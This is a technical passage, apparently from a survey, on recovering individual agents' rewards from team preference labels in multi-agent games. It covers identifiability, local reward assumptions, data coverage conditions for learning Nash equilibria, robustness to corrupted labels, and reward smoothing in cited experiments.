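The team rewards in the two-agent game are 4 for CC, 2 for CD and DC, and 0 for DD. A team judge therefore prefers CC to DD with probability $\sigma(4) \approx 0.982$ and CC to DC with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.881$. At least three simple sets of payoffs give exactly these probabilities.

| Payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) | CC | CD | DC | DD | Only equilibrium |
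|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | DD |
| Equal split of the sum | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | CC |
| Payment of 2 to each cooperator | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | CC |

An agent loses 1 by cooperating under the true payoffs, gains 1 under the equal split, and gains 2 with the payment. So the labels don't determine whether the agents face a social dilemma.

We can get all three from one formula. Suppose an agent that defects has to pay the other agent a fine of $K$. Agent 1's reward becomes

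$$r_1 + K(c_1 - c_2) = (K-1)c_1 + (3-K)c_2,$$

and agent 2's changes by the opposite amount. The true payoffs have $K = 0$, the equal split has $K = 2$ and the payment to cooperators has $K = 3$. Cooperating changes an agent's own reward by $K - 1$, so DD is the only equilibrium if $K$ is below 1, and CC is the only one if $K$ is above 1. The fine moves reward from one agent to the other without changing the total, so a team judge's choices are the same for every $K$.

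The same trick works in any Markov game with a fixed number of steps. Given any joint policy that chooses a definite action for each agent in each state, we can change the rewards so that whenever an agent departs from the policy, it loses $K$ and the next agent on a list gains $K$, with the first agent following the last. If no agent's original return can vary by more than $M$, and $K$ is larger than $M$, an agent that departs always loses more than it could gain, so the policy is a Nash equilibrium. These transfers sum to zero, so they leave the labels unchanged. Team labels alone therefore can't rule out any such policy as an equilibrium, however bad it is for the team.

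The ambiguity in team labels is worse than the ambiguity in per-agent labels, which usually doesn't change the equilibria. It also rules out less ambitious goals than exact recovery. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* replaces exact recovery with a weaker goal that it calls strategic identifiability. But team labels don't even show whether agent 1 would cooperate or defect when it acts for itself.

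### When the split matters

A single planner who controls all the agents and maximises the sum of their rewards does not need to know how that sum is split among them. The $d_i$ cancel in the planner's objective, and CC is the best joint action under all three sets of payoffs. The methods of Bui and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues don't need the split either, because they model one shared reward from the start. Zhang and colleagues have a label for each agent, but in their experiments they still standardise the predicted rewards and add them up before training the team.

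The split does matter if a developer trains each agent on its own part of the fitted reward. In the two-agent game, the agents then learn to cooperate or defect depending on a $K$ that came from the algorithm's starting values. The equal split is a sensible choice for a developer who only wants a good team result. It gives every agent the reward $R/n$, so no agent can gain by leaving a joint policy that is best for the team, although there may be other, worse equilibria. But the equal split removes every conflict of interest by construction, so an analyst can't use it to find out whether the agents' interests conflict.

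Even a planner needs to know how the team reward is split between the agents once the team changes. Suppose agent 3 replaces agent 2, and agent 3's own reward is always 0. The true team reward is now $3c_3 - c_1$, which is highest, at 3, when agent 3 cooperates and agent 1 defects. A planner who had inferred the equal split would take agent 1's reward to be $c_1 + c_3$ and tell both agents to cooperate, for a true total of 2. The two versions of agent 1's reward were equally good for planning with agent 2 because, under either version, the two agents' rewards added up to the same team reward.

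Extra data can help if they concern individual agents. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity when each contains information the other lacks. Team labels determine $r_1 + r_2$, and labels for agent 1 determine $r_1$, so subtraction gives $r_2$. The subtraction requires both judges to use the same unit of reward. If agent 1's judge is twice as consistent as the team judge and the analyst doesn't know it, agent 1's rewards come out twice as large as they should. The subtraction then gives $4c_1 - 4c_2$ for agent 2 instead of $3c_1 - c_2$.

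### Assuming that rewards are local

Without such data, one has to restrict the rewards themselves. A common restriction is that they are local, which means that $r_i$ depends on the state and on agent $i$'s own action only:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_i r_i(s,a_i).$$

Suppose the comparisons cover all joint actions and, leaving aside the constant and the ambiguity over time, take $R$ as known. Hold the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$ fixed and change agent $i$'s action from $b_i$ to $a_i$. All the other terms cancel:

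$$r_i(s,a_i) - r_i(s,b_i) = R(s,a_i,a_{-i}) - R(s,b_i,a_{-i}).$$

The right-hand side is known, so any two local solutions must agree on these differences. They can differ only by an offset $c_i(s)$ that does not depend on the action. Both solutions have the same sum, so

$$\sum_i c_i(s) = 0 \quad \text{in every state}.$$

With ten agents and two actions each, this leaves nine free dimensions per state instead of 9,216.

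Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, prove a closely related theorem. They fit a sum of individual terms to estimates of the team's future return, using data in which the agents choose their actions independently and every joint action occurs. Applied to the team reward in a single state, their formula for the least-squares solution is

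$$\hat r_i(a_i) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_i] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[R] + w_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 0.$$

The first term is the average team reward when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$. The second is a baseline, and the $w_i$ are the free offsets. In the two-agent game, if each agent cooperates half the time, the average team reward is 3 when agent 1 cooperates, 1 when it defects and 2 overall. With zero offsets, the formula gives agent 1 a reward of $3 - 1 = 2$ for cooperating and $1 - 1 = 0$ for defecting. Agent 2 gets the same rewards, and the fitted sums are 4, 2, 2 and 0, which match the team rewards.

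### A cooperator's reward with the wrong sign

The fit is perfect, but it assigns agent 1 a reward of +2 for cooperating, when the true reward is −1. The local fit returns the effect of an agent's action on the whole team, measured against defecting. This effect is the agent's credit, and here it has the opposite sign from the agent's own reward.

The error follows a general pattern. Suppose each agent's reward is a sum of separate effects, one from each agent's action:

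$$r_i(s,a) = \sum_j u_{ij}(s,a_j).$$

Here $u_{ij}$ is the effect of agent $j$'s action on agent $i$'s reward. Up to an offset, the local fit for agent $j$ returns $\sum_i u_{ij}(s,a_j)$, the total effect of its action on all agents' rewards. The effect on agent $j$'s own reward, $u_{jj}$, is only one term of that sum. The sum equals $u_{jj}$ when agent $j$'s actions don't affect anyone else's reward, which is unlikely in most teams. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes this separable form for two players to help identify rewards from observed behaviour, but team labels determine only the sums over $i$.

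One might hope that the labels would at least expose a false assumption. If rewards are local, the team reward must satisfy

$$R(CC) - R(CD) - R(DC) + R(DD) = 0,$$

and an analyst can check this. But the two-agent game passes the test, since $4 - 2 - 2 + 0 = 0$, although its rewards are not local. The test only checks whether the actions have separate effects on the total. Whose reward they affect makes no difference.

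Per-agent labels would expose the problem. If agent 1's reward were local, its judge would be indifferent between CC and CD, because agent 1 does the same thing in both, but the actual judge prefers CC with probability 0.953. The practical reward model of Zhang and colleagues also takes the state and one agent's action as input, so it could not represent agent 1's payoffs here. The restriction is milder in richer environments, where the state may reflect another agent's influence.

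When the team reward fails the test, the size of the fitted contribution depends on the data. Suppose mutual cooperation earns the team an additional 4, making the sums 8, 2, 2 and 0. Under the formula from Wang and colleagues, the fitted gain from cooperating is 4 if each agent cooperates half the time in the data, 5.6 if they cooperate 90% of the time, and 2.4 if they cooperate 10% of the time. *COSAC* (2026) fits per-agent terms to team rewards by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large values, and describes the result as the best additive approximation under the policy that produced the data. It accurately calls the terms attributions, and they are misleading only if someone reads them as what the agents want.

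### Offsets that change behaviour

In a one-step game, the offsets $c_i(s)$ don't change an agent's best action, because they add the same amount to its reward whatever it does. This also holds over many steps if the agent can't influence which states occur. If it can, an offset gives it a reason to seek out some states and avoid others.

For example, suppose the agents play two rounds with the fitted rewards $2c_i$. The second round takes place in room A if agent 1 cooperates in the first round, and in room B if it defects. We then add 3 to agent 1's reward in room B and subtract 3 from agent 2's. In the table, both agents cooperate in all other moves.

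| Agent 1's first move | Agent 1's return without offsets | Agent 1's return with offsets | Team return |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 |
| D | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 6 |

Agent 1 should cooperate throughout if there are no offsets, but with them it should defect first to reach room B, and the team loses 2. The offsets don't change the team returns, so team labels can't be used to tell which version is right.

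The offsets $w_i$ of Wang and colleagues look the same but don't cause this problem, because they apply to action values instead of rewards. An action value already includes the future rewards the agent expects after taking the action, so adding the same number to all of an agent's action values in a state doesn't change which one is highest. A method can therefore ignore the offsets if it splits the team's *value* and lets each agent pick the action that maximizes its term, but not if it splits the team's *reward* and then trains each agent on its part.

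### One reward function for all agents

A developer can remove the offsets by using a single local function $\rho(s, a_i)$ for every agent. The $n$ offsets are then equal, and because they must sum to zero, each is zero. In practice, this means using one neural network with shared parameters. If the network also receives the agent's identity number as input, it can give agents different offsets, which then need not be zero.

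A shared local function must give agents the same reward when they take the same action in the same state. Suppose agent 2's cooperation gives agent 1 a benefit of 5 instead of 3. The team reward is then $2c_1 + 4c_2$, and a team judge prefers DC, where only agent 2 cooperates, to CD with probability 0.881. A shared local function gives both outcomes the same total, so it predicts 0.5. Separate local functions fit the labels and give agents 1 and 2 rewards of 2 and 4 for cooperating, but cooperating still lowers each agent's own reward by 1. The separate functions misattribute the difference in how much the agents help each other to a difference in their own rewards.

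Sharing a reward function without locality doesn't solve the problem either. If both agents use the same function of their own action and the other agent's action, the labels imply that each agent gets 2 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. When only one cooperates, the labels imply that the two rewards add up to 2, but not how they are divided, so every value of the fine $K$ gives a valid answer. The true payoffs, the equal split and the payment to cooperators all treat the two agents alike.

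Another way to remove the offsets is to change the teams. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes observing agents in different groups to narrow down the rewards that explain their behaviour. It notes that forming the groups takes only one extra agent, and that in the best case three groups are enough.

The idea also works with team labels if rewards are local and each agent keeps the same reward function in every group. Suppose three agents play in pairs, and we collect team labels for each pair. Within a pair, the two agents' offsets must add up to the same number in every state. Together, the three pairs force each agent's offset to be constant across states, and a constant doesn't affect comparisons when the number of steps is fixed. But regrouping doesn't reveal the size of the fines. If a defector always pays $K$ to its current partner, the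 payment cancels in every pair, so the labels from three agents playing the original game fit any value of $K$.

### A judge who reports conflicts

All of this assumes that the judge adds up the agents' returns. Weighting the returns by known amounts doesn't change much. If the judge counts agent 1 double, for example, the free functions only have to satisfy $2d_1 + d_2 = 0$, which leaves just as many free dimensions. A judge whose answers depend on more than a weighted sum could reveal more about the individual rewards.

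Bianconi's thesis contains such a rule. The judge may call two trajectories incomparable when each is better on some objective, and may also declare them equal. Existing methods usually discard the incomparable pairs. Bianconi's Model A gives each of the four answers a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Applied to agents, with $\Delta_i$ for the difference in agent $i$'s return, the score for "the first is better" is $\sum_i \Delta_i / \sqrt{n}$, and "the second is better" has the same score with the sign flipped. "Equal" has a constant score. The score for "incomparable" is the distance between the vector of differences and its own average,

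$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)^2},$$

minus another constant. It is high when one agent gains and another loses.

In the two-agent game, DC and CD both have a team return of 2, so a judge who only adds up returns has no preference between them under any split. The table shows how often a judge who follows Model A would answer "incomparable" about this pair, with both of the model's constants set to zero.

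| Payoffs | Difference for agent 1, agent 2 | Probability of "incomparable" |
|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 4, −4 | 0.99 |
| Equal split | 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Payment of 2 to each cooperator | −2, 2 | 0.85 |
| True payoffs with the agents swapped | −4, 4 | 0.99 |

Under this rule, the three splits that were indistinguishable now give different answers. If an analyst discards the incomparable pairs, the difference disappears, because the remaining answers again depend only on the sum.

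The last row swaps the two agents' reward functions. Agent 1's reward becomes $3c_1 - c_2$, so each agent gains 3 by cooperating and lowers the other's reward by 1, and CC replaces DD as the only equilibrium. Yet the swap changes none of the judge's probabilities, because Model A treats the agents alike. Each comparison reveals the sum of the agents' return differences and the size of the gap between them, but not which agent's difference is larger. Enough comparisons determine both return functions up to constants and a single swap, so one reliable answer about a named agent would show which function belongs to which agent.

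The same problem affects every rule that treats agents alike, such as preferring the trajectory in which the worst-off agent does better. If the judge's answer depends only on the returns, regardless of which agent received each one, swapping two agents' reward functions can't change the answer.

With three or more agents, many changes to the rewards besides swapping them between agents leave Model A's predictions unchanged. The agents' returns on a trajectory can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate per agent. The model depends only on how far apart two points are along the line where all returns are equal, and how far apart they are at right angles to it. With three agents, rotating all the points about that line by any angle changes neither distance, so infinitely many sets of rewards fit the comparisons equally well. This agrees with the result from *On Generalizing Preference-based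 Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* for three or more reward dimensions.

The experimental evidence for such rules is encouraging but comes only from simulations. In the test that Model C failed, Model A recovered weights of 1.35, 2.21 and 3.34 for the objective whose true weights were 1, 2 and 3. For the other objective, it recovered 5.33, −1.00 and −6.16 instead of 4, −1 and −5. Bianconi also proves that no rule satisfying the thesis's requirements for a rational judge has a convex loss, so an optimiser may stop at a solution that isn't the best. However, ten runs from different starting points on a small grid world with three objectives reached nearly the same loss.

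The rule needs a lot of data. In the grid world, Bianconi's Model B, a similar rule, had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, at most 1) of 0.90 when trained on all 44,850 pairs, 0.68 with 5,000 and 0.31 with 500. All the labels came from simulated judges who knew every objective exactly, and Bianconi knows of no public dataset in which people could answer "incomparable". A person judging a team would have to work out how each agent fared before reporting a conflict between agents.

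## Which joint trajectories have to be compared?

So far, the judge could compare any two joint trajectories. In practice, an analyst often has a fixed set of recordings that lacks some joint actions. How much the missing actions matter depends on the aim. With per-agent labels, one comparison per agent can confirm that DD is an equilibrium of the two-agent game, but recovering an agent's whole payoff table takes three comparisons.

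### Agents that always act alike

Suppose an analyst fits local rewards to team labels, and the recordings contain only CC and DD, perhaps because the agents trained together and learned to match each other. Let $x_i$ be the fitted gain in agent $i$'s reward when it cooperates instead of defecting. The team judge prefers CC to DD with probability 0.982, so the log-odds are 4 and

$$x_1 + x_2 = 4.$$

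The solutions include (2, 2), (4, 0) and (5, −1). Longer recordings don't rule out any of these. If one recording has three more rounds of CC than the other, the log-odds are 12, which gives the same equation multiplied by 3.

Adding CD to the recordings separates the agents' contributions. Only agent 1 acts differently in CD and DD, and the judge prefers CD to DD with probability 0.881, so $x_1 = 2$. The first equation then gives $x_2 = 2$. These values are now unique, but they are still the agents' contributions to the team, not their own rewards.

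A few such recordings may not be enough. Suppose 9,900 comparisons are between CC and DD, and 100 are between CD and DD. The standard error of $x_1 + x_2$ is about 0.08, but that of $x_1 - x_2$ is about 0.62. The model would predict the team's usual behaviour very well, but how the reward is divided between the agents would remain uncertain.

With more agents, the analyst needs one comparison per agent, between two joint actions that differ only in that agent's action. Ten agents with two actions each require ten comparisons, which involve eleven joint actions if they all share a baseline. Without the assumption that rewards are local, determining the team reward for all 1,024 joint actions up to a constant would take 1,023 comparisons.

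### Checking an equilibrium

With per-agent labels, checking whether DD is an equilibrium requires comparing only two pairs of trajectories. Agent 1's judge compares DD with CD, and agent 2's judge compares DD with DC. Each judge prefers DD with probability 0.731, so each agent's reward would fall by 1 if it alone cooperated. Neither comparison includes CC, so the labels would be the same if CC gave each agent a reward of 100. DD would still be an equilibrium in that case, but CC would be one too.

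Recordings of DD alone are useless for recovering each agent's rewards, because the judge can only compare DD with itself and chooses at random. Adding CC doesn't help. Each agent's judge then prefers CC with probability 0.881 under both the true payoffs and the equal split, so the comparisons can't distinguish the two, even though CC is the only equilibrium under the equal split.

The judge must also compare the right pairs. Suppose the recordings include DD, CD and DC, but agent 1's judge only ever compares DC with CD. From the log-odds of 4, the analyst can tell that agent 1 does better in DC, but not whether it would lose by moving from DD to CD. A chain of comparisons can replace a missing one. For example, the analyst can work out the difference between DD and CD by comparing DD with CC and CC with CD, although the estimation errors accumulate.

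With team labels, comparing DD with CD and DC shows only the change in the team reward, +2, not the deviating agent's loss of 1. An analyst who mistook the +2 for agent 1's own gain would conclude that DD is not an equilibrium, and comparing all four joint actions wouldn't correct the error.

In other games, more coverage can sometimes make up for coarser feedback. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) studies agents that form groups. With semi-bandit feedback, which usually means seeing the parts of an outcome separately, it is enough for the data to cover the groupings that could form when one agent changes its choice. With bandit feedback, which usually means seeing only a total, the method needs a stricter condition on the data. For team labels, no amount of coverage is enough unless the analyst also restricts the rewards.

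### Three kinds of coverage

Zhang and colleagues turn these ideas into a theory of learning an equilibrium from a fixed set of per-agent labels. They assume a linear Markov game, in which a known list of $d$ numbers, called features, describes each state and joint action. Write this list as $\psi(s,a)$. Agent $i$'s reward at step $h$ is a weighted sum of the features,

$$r_{h,i}(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top \theta_{h,i},$$

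with unknown weights $\theta_{h,i}$. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features. Linearity lets an analyst use data on some joint actions to estimate the rewards of others that share their features. If every state and joint action has its own indicator feature, nothing carries over, and the model is an ordinary payoff table.

Let $\psi(\tau)$ be the features of all the steps of a trajectory, placed one after another. The preference covariance matrix is

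$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{(\tau,\tau')} \big(\psi(\tau)-\psi(\tau')\big)\big(\psi(\tau)-\psi(\tau')\big)^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that makes the matrix invertible. With indicator features, this is $\lambda I + D^\top D$, where $D$ is the matrix of visit-count differences from the earlier sections. The uncertainty about any combination $x$ of the rewards is proportional to $\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$.

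For example, suppose agent 1's judge compares DD with CD 100 times, and $\lambda = 1$. The formula gives 0.10 for the difference between the rewards of DD and CD, and 1.41 for the difference between those of DC and CC, the same as it would without any data.

Zhang and colleagues measure how well the data cover a joint policy by summing this uncertainty over the states and actions the policy is expected to visit, and adding a similar term for the transition probabilities. They define three kinds of coverage, which differ in which policies must have a small total. The last column counts the joint actions involved when ten agents with two actions each play a one-step game whose equilibrium has no random choices.

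| Coverage | Policies with small uncertainty | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | One Nash equilibrium | 1 |
| Unilateral | That equilibrium, and every policy in which one agent departs from it | 11 |
| Uniform | All joint policies | 1,024 |

In a longer game, an agent that departs from the equilibrium may reach states that never occur when every agent follows it. Unilateral coverage includes the states reached this way while the other agents keep following their equilibrium policies.

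The definition is flawed because it measures uncertainty about the reward of each joint action, and comparisons never determine the constant in a reward function. With indicator features and $\lambda = 1$, the uncertainty about any joint action in one round of the two-agent game stays above 0.5 no matter how many labels the analyst collects. The constant doesn't affect the equilibria, so it is better to measure uncertainty about differences in reward, as Nika and colleagues do in their version of unilateral coverage. However, their uniform condition requires the comparisons to be informative about every possible combination of features, so it can hold only if the features cannot represent a constant.

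### Why covering the equilibrium is not enough

A single agent can often learn well from fixed data that cover only the optimal policy. It treats unfamiliar actions as bad, an approach called pessimism, so it has no reason to leave the policy the data cover. In a game, the same assumption can make a learner miss a profitable deviation. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, showed that in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, data covering only one equilibrium are not enough to learn an equilibrium, even if they include the rewards themselves.

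Zhang and colleagues use a pair of one-step games to extend the result to preferences. The row player wants the number in the table to be high, and the column player wants it to be low.

| | Game 1, $a_1$ | Game 1, $a_2$ | Game 2, $a_1$ | Game 2, $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$b_1$** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **$b_2$** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is $(a_1, b_1)$ in game 1 and $(a_2, b_2)$ in game 2. The dataset contains only these two joint actions, so it includes the equilibrium of whichever game the players are in. But both joint actions are worth 0.5 in both games, so each label is equally likely to favor either option, and the data have the same distribution in both games.

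An algorithm must still recommend something. Let $p$ be the probability that the column player chooses $a_1$, and $q$ the probability that the row player chooses $b_1$. In each game, a player loses 0.5 by choosing the wrong action, whatever the other player does. The Nash gap is therefore

$$\tfrac12(2-p-q) \ \text{ in game 1,} \qquad \tfrac12(p+q) \ \text{ in game 2.}$$

The two gaps add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more for any $p$ and $q$. More labels on the same two joint actions wouldn't change this.

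The proof also uses a more general argument. Anyone with reward data can simulate preference labels, so a method that could find an equilibrium from labels with only single-policy coverage could also find one from rewards, which contradicts the earlier result.

### Why unilateral coverage is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium under unilateral coverage. It first fits each agent's reward weights to that agent's labels and builds a confidence set, a range of weights that very probably includes the true ones. For every possible joint policy $\pi$, it then computes a low estimate of what each agent gets from $\pi$ and a high estimate of the most that agent could get by switching. It subtracts the low estimate from the high one and sums the results over the agents to get the estimated gap $\widehat{\text{Gap}}(\pi)$. The algorithm returns the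 policy $\hat\pi$ with the smallest estimated gap.

Because the estimates err on the side of caution, the estimated gap is very probably at least as large as the true one. If $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium that the data cover, then

$$\text{Gap}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \widehat{\text{Gap}}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \widehat{\text{Gap}}(\pi^*).$$

The second inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ has the smallest estimated gap of all policies. The true gap of $\pi^*$ is zero, so its estimated gap is entirely estimation error. That error comes from estimating the value of following $\pi^*$ and the value of the best unilateral deviation from it. Unilateral coverage makes both errors small, so the data don't need to cover any other policy.

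Suppose the data for the two-agent game cover DD, CD and DC. The estimated gap of DD is close to zero. The estimated gap of CC is large because the data include what an agent would get by defecting from CC but not what it would get if both cooperated, so the algorithm's estimate for CC is low. The algorithm therefore returns DD. It would do so even if CC gave each agent a reward of 100, in which case DD would be an equilibrium but much worse than CC.

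The final bound in the paper omits a sum over agents that appears in the preceding step of the proof. Restoring it can multiply the bound by up to the number of agents. Nika and colleagues' corresponding bounds grow in proportion to that number. Zhang and colleagues also note that their algorithm is not computationally efficient because it must search over all joint policies.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) argues that unilateral coverage is circular, because an analyst would already have to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are sufficient for finding it. The paper instead states its coverage condition relative to a reference policy.

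This objection is serious for someone deciding which recordings to collect. It matters less once the data exist, because the algorithm doesn't need to know the equilibrium in advance. With the unknown constants removed, the estimated gap of its output also serves as a check. If the estimate is small, the true gap is very probably small too. A large estimate could mean insufficient data or an output far from equilibrium.

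Unilateral deviations also help in choosing a reward model. If the recordings contain only CC and DD, a local model, which ignores agent 2's action, fits agent 1's labels as well as a model that includes it. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) proposes choosing between payoff models using both the joint actions the agents would play and those with one agent's action replaced.

### Experiments with different mixtures of data

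Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage in four simulated tasks. In Spread, agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents has a target landmark that only the other agent knows, so they have to communicate. In Tag, three agents chase a faster one, whose policy is fixed. In Overcooked, two agents cook and serve dishes in a small kitchen.

The recordings came from four kinds of team: experts, partly trained "rookies", agents acting at random, and "unilateral" teams of one rookie with a group of experts. The researchers mixed these in four ratios. Each dataset had 38,400 trajectories (960 in Overcooked) and ten times as many labelled pairs. The researchers generated the labels with the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the average return of the policies learned with their main method.

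| Dataset | Expert : unilateral : rookie : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 |

In Overcooked, the return was 238.89 with diversified data but only 3.36 with expert data alone. The data mixture made almost no difference in Spread. In Tag, which requires precise movement, a larger share of expert data mattered more than diversity.

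The best evidence for unilateral data is the comparison of Mix-Expert with Mix-Unilateral, which replaces a third of the expert recordings with unilateral ones. In Overcooked, this raised the return from 35.26 to 221.80, though results varied a lot between runs. With a second learning method, MABCQ, the return rose from 50.32 to 215.01. In Reference, the replacement changed nothing, and the improvement came from adding recordings of random teams to the expert data.

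Even the Overcooked result has more than one explanation. Unilateral teams provide deviations by one agent, but they also provide play of intermediate quality, which Mix-Expert lacks. A dataset with experts, random teams and full teams of rookies, but no unilateral teams, would help separate the two effects, but none of the four datasets has this mix. The deviations were also limited to what rookies happened to do, whereas the theorem requires coverage of every deviation.

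Diverse data were not enough either. The main method penalises actions that are rare in the dataset, and without this penalty it scored 0 in Overcooked even on diversified data. In a test with larger teams in Spread, Mix-Unilateral did slightly better than Pure-Expert at every team size from four to seven agents, but with seven agents both did worse than acting at random.

These experiments measure how well the learned policies perform, not how well the method recovers individual rewards, and they don't report Nash gaps. An appendix compares predicted with true rewards, but doesn't give separate results for each agent. It standardises both and reports the mean squared error, which would be 2 if they were uncorrelated.

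In Overcooked, this error was 2.04 with diversified data and 1.72 with expert data alone, even though the diversified data produced by far the better policy. Zhang and colleagues explain that rewarding agents for cooking a dish leads to nearly the same returns as rewarding them for delivering it, but counts as a large error at each step. High returns are therefore weak evidence that a method has recovered the rewards.

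### Corrupted comparisons

Rare comparisons are also easy to corrupt. Suppose agent 1's judge has labelled 1,000 pairs, and only 10 of them compare DD with CD. An attacker who can change 1% of the data can relabel all 10 to favour CD. If the other 990 labels are correct but give no information about this difference, the analyst will wrongly conclude that agent 1 gains by cooperating.

Nika and colleagues analyse this problem for linear Markov games. Their attacker sees the whole dataset, then can alter both the trajectories and the labels in up to a fraction $\epsilon < 1/2$ of the $m$ comparisons. The coverage conditions apply to the data before the attack. One condition is on the differences between the features of compared trajectories, which carry the information about rewards. Another is on the features at each step, which the algorithm needs to estimate transitions.

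Under uniform coverage, the algorithm first fits each agent's rewards with a version of logistic regression that resists outliers. It then minimises an estimated Nash gap, much as in the method of Zhang and colleagues. For $n$ agents, the bound on the true gap has the form

$$n\,\epsilon^{1-o(1)} + \frac{n}{\sqrt m},$$

leaving out factors that depend on the game and on the coverage. The first term is nearly proportional to the share of corrupted data. The theorem also requires the coverage constant to be at least five times $\epsilon$, which rules out cases like the ten comparisons above.

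With only unilateral coverage, the reward weights may be far from the true ones even when they predict the labels well. The algorithm therefore searches all the weights that fit the data about equally well for those that make the Nash gap largest. It can't compute the exact search direction, so it uses the average difference in features between the two policies that generated the data. The first term of the bound becomes $n\sqrt\epsilon$. Ignoring the other factors, corrupting 1% of the data now contributes 0.1 per agent instead of about 0.01. The bound also grows as coverage gets weaker. Nika and colleagues leave open whether the square root is unavoidable.

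Both methods have to search over all joint policies, which is infeasible in large games. Nika and colleagues therefore also give a faster algorithm for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and no agent can gain by committing to a policy of its own before it sees the signal. The bound still contains $n\sqrt\epsilon$, plus a term that shrinks as the algorithm runs longer.

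These guarantees may have little practical use for long trajectories. The corruption term in the full bound for uniform coverage includes a factor of $e^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For trajectories of 26 steps, the length Zhang and colleagues used in three of their tasks, this factor is about 200 billion. The exponential factor probably arises because the logistic function is almost flat when returns are far apart, so the labels carry little information about the size of the difference. Nika and colleagues have not yet tested their algorithms in experiments, so it is unclear how much corruption the algorithms could withstand in practice.

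## How do learning methods divide a team judgment among agents and time steps?

Infinitely many sets of individual rewards fit the same team labels. Which set a learning algorithm outputs, and how it divides reward over time, dep

ends on design choices unrelated to the labels, such as a penalty, a neural network's inputs or its starting values. A method can train a strong team with completely wrong individual rewards, so it also matters whether a paper measured team performance or the accuracy of the individual rewards.

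### Smoothing over time

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward network on labels for complete trajectories and found that its predictions tended to be close to zero at most steps, with spikes at a few. Spikes can fit the labels as well as evenly spread rewards do, but agents learn less from them because most actions get no feedback. Expert teams often follow a fixed routine from the first step, so the network can also take the shortcut of recognising them by that routine and putting the reward there.

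Their remedy is to penalise changes in predicted reward between adjacent steps. Let $y_i$ be 1 if agent $i$'s label favours $\tau$ and −1 if it favours $\tau'$, and let $\hat r$ and $\hat G_i$ be the predicted rewards and returns. The loss averages two terms over the data:

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\Big(y_i\big(\hat G_i(\tau)-\hat G_i(\tau')\big)\Big) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}\sum_h \big\|\hat r(s_h,a_h)-\hat r(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\big\|^2 .$$

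The first term applies the Bradley-Terry model to each agent separately. The second is the smoothing penalty, with strength $\alpha$. Dividing by the variance prevents the network from lowering the penalty just by shrinking all the rewards.

If several reward functions fit the labels equally well, the penalty favours the one that changes least from step to step relative to its overall spread, which may not be the true one. In the three-round game discussed earlier, agent 1 could receive the benefit of agent 2's cooperation either at once or one round late, and no label on complete games could distinguish the two. If the recordings contain every sequence of moves equally often and $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is 4.0 for the original rewards and about 3.6 for the delayed ones. Training a model that can represent both would therefore favour the incorrect, delayed rewards.

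Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty by removing it. The table shows the average return over ten runs on diversified data.

| Task | With smoothing | Without smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | −20.82 ± 0.53 | −22.21 ± 0.72 |
| Reference | −18.89 ± 0.78 | −21.86 ± 0.73 |
| Tag | 28.88 ± 1.02 | 30.77 ± 0.57 |
| Overcooked | 238.89 ± 3.50 | 240.00 ± 0.00 |

Smoothing helped in Spread and Reference but not in Tag or Overcooked. In Tag, the chasing agents earn a reward only at the moment of a catch, so the true reward is a spike. The Overcooked result is less informative because $\alpha$ was 0.001 there, compared with 1 in the other tasks, so there was almost no smoothing to test.

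Smoothing with $\alpha = 1$ slightly raised the loss on the labels, from 0.350 to 0.361 in Spread and from 0.358 to 0.393 in Reference, so a better fit to the labels does not explain the improvement in either. A more likely explanation is that the policies learned more easily from the smoother rewards.

### Whose labels did the experiments use?

The loss and the theory behind it both use one label per agent, but the accompanying text describes the aim as finding rewards for which the *team* returns match the preferences. The appendix doesn't resolve this, because Zhang and colleagues simulated the labels by applying the Bradley-Terry model to standardised returns without specifying whether these were each agent's returns or the team's. The two kinds of label are the same if all the agents in a task share one reward.

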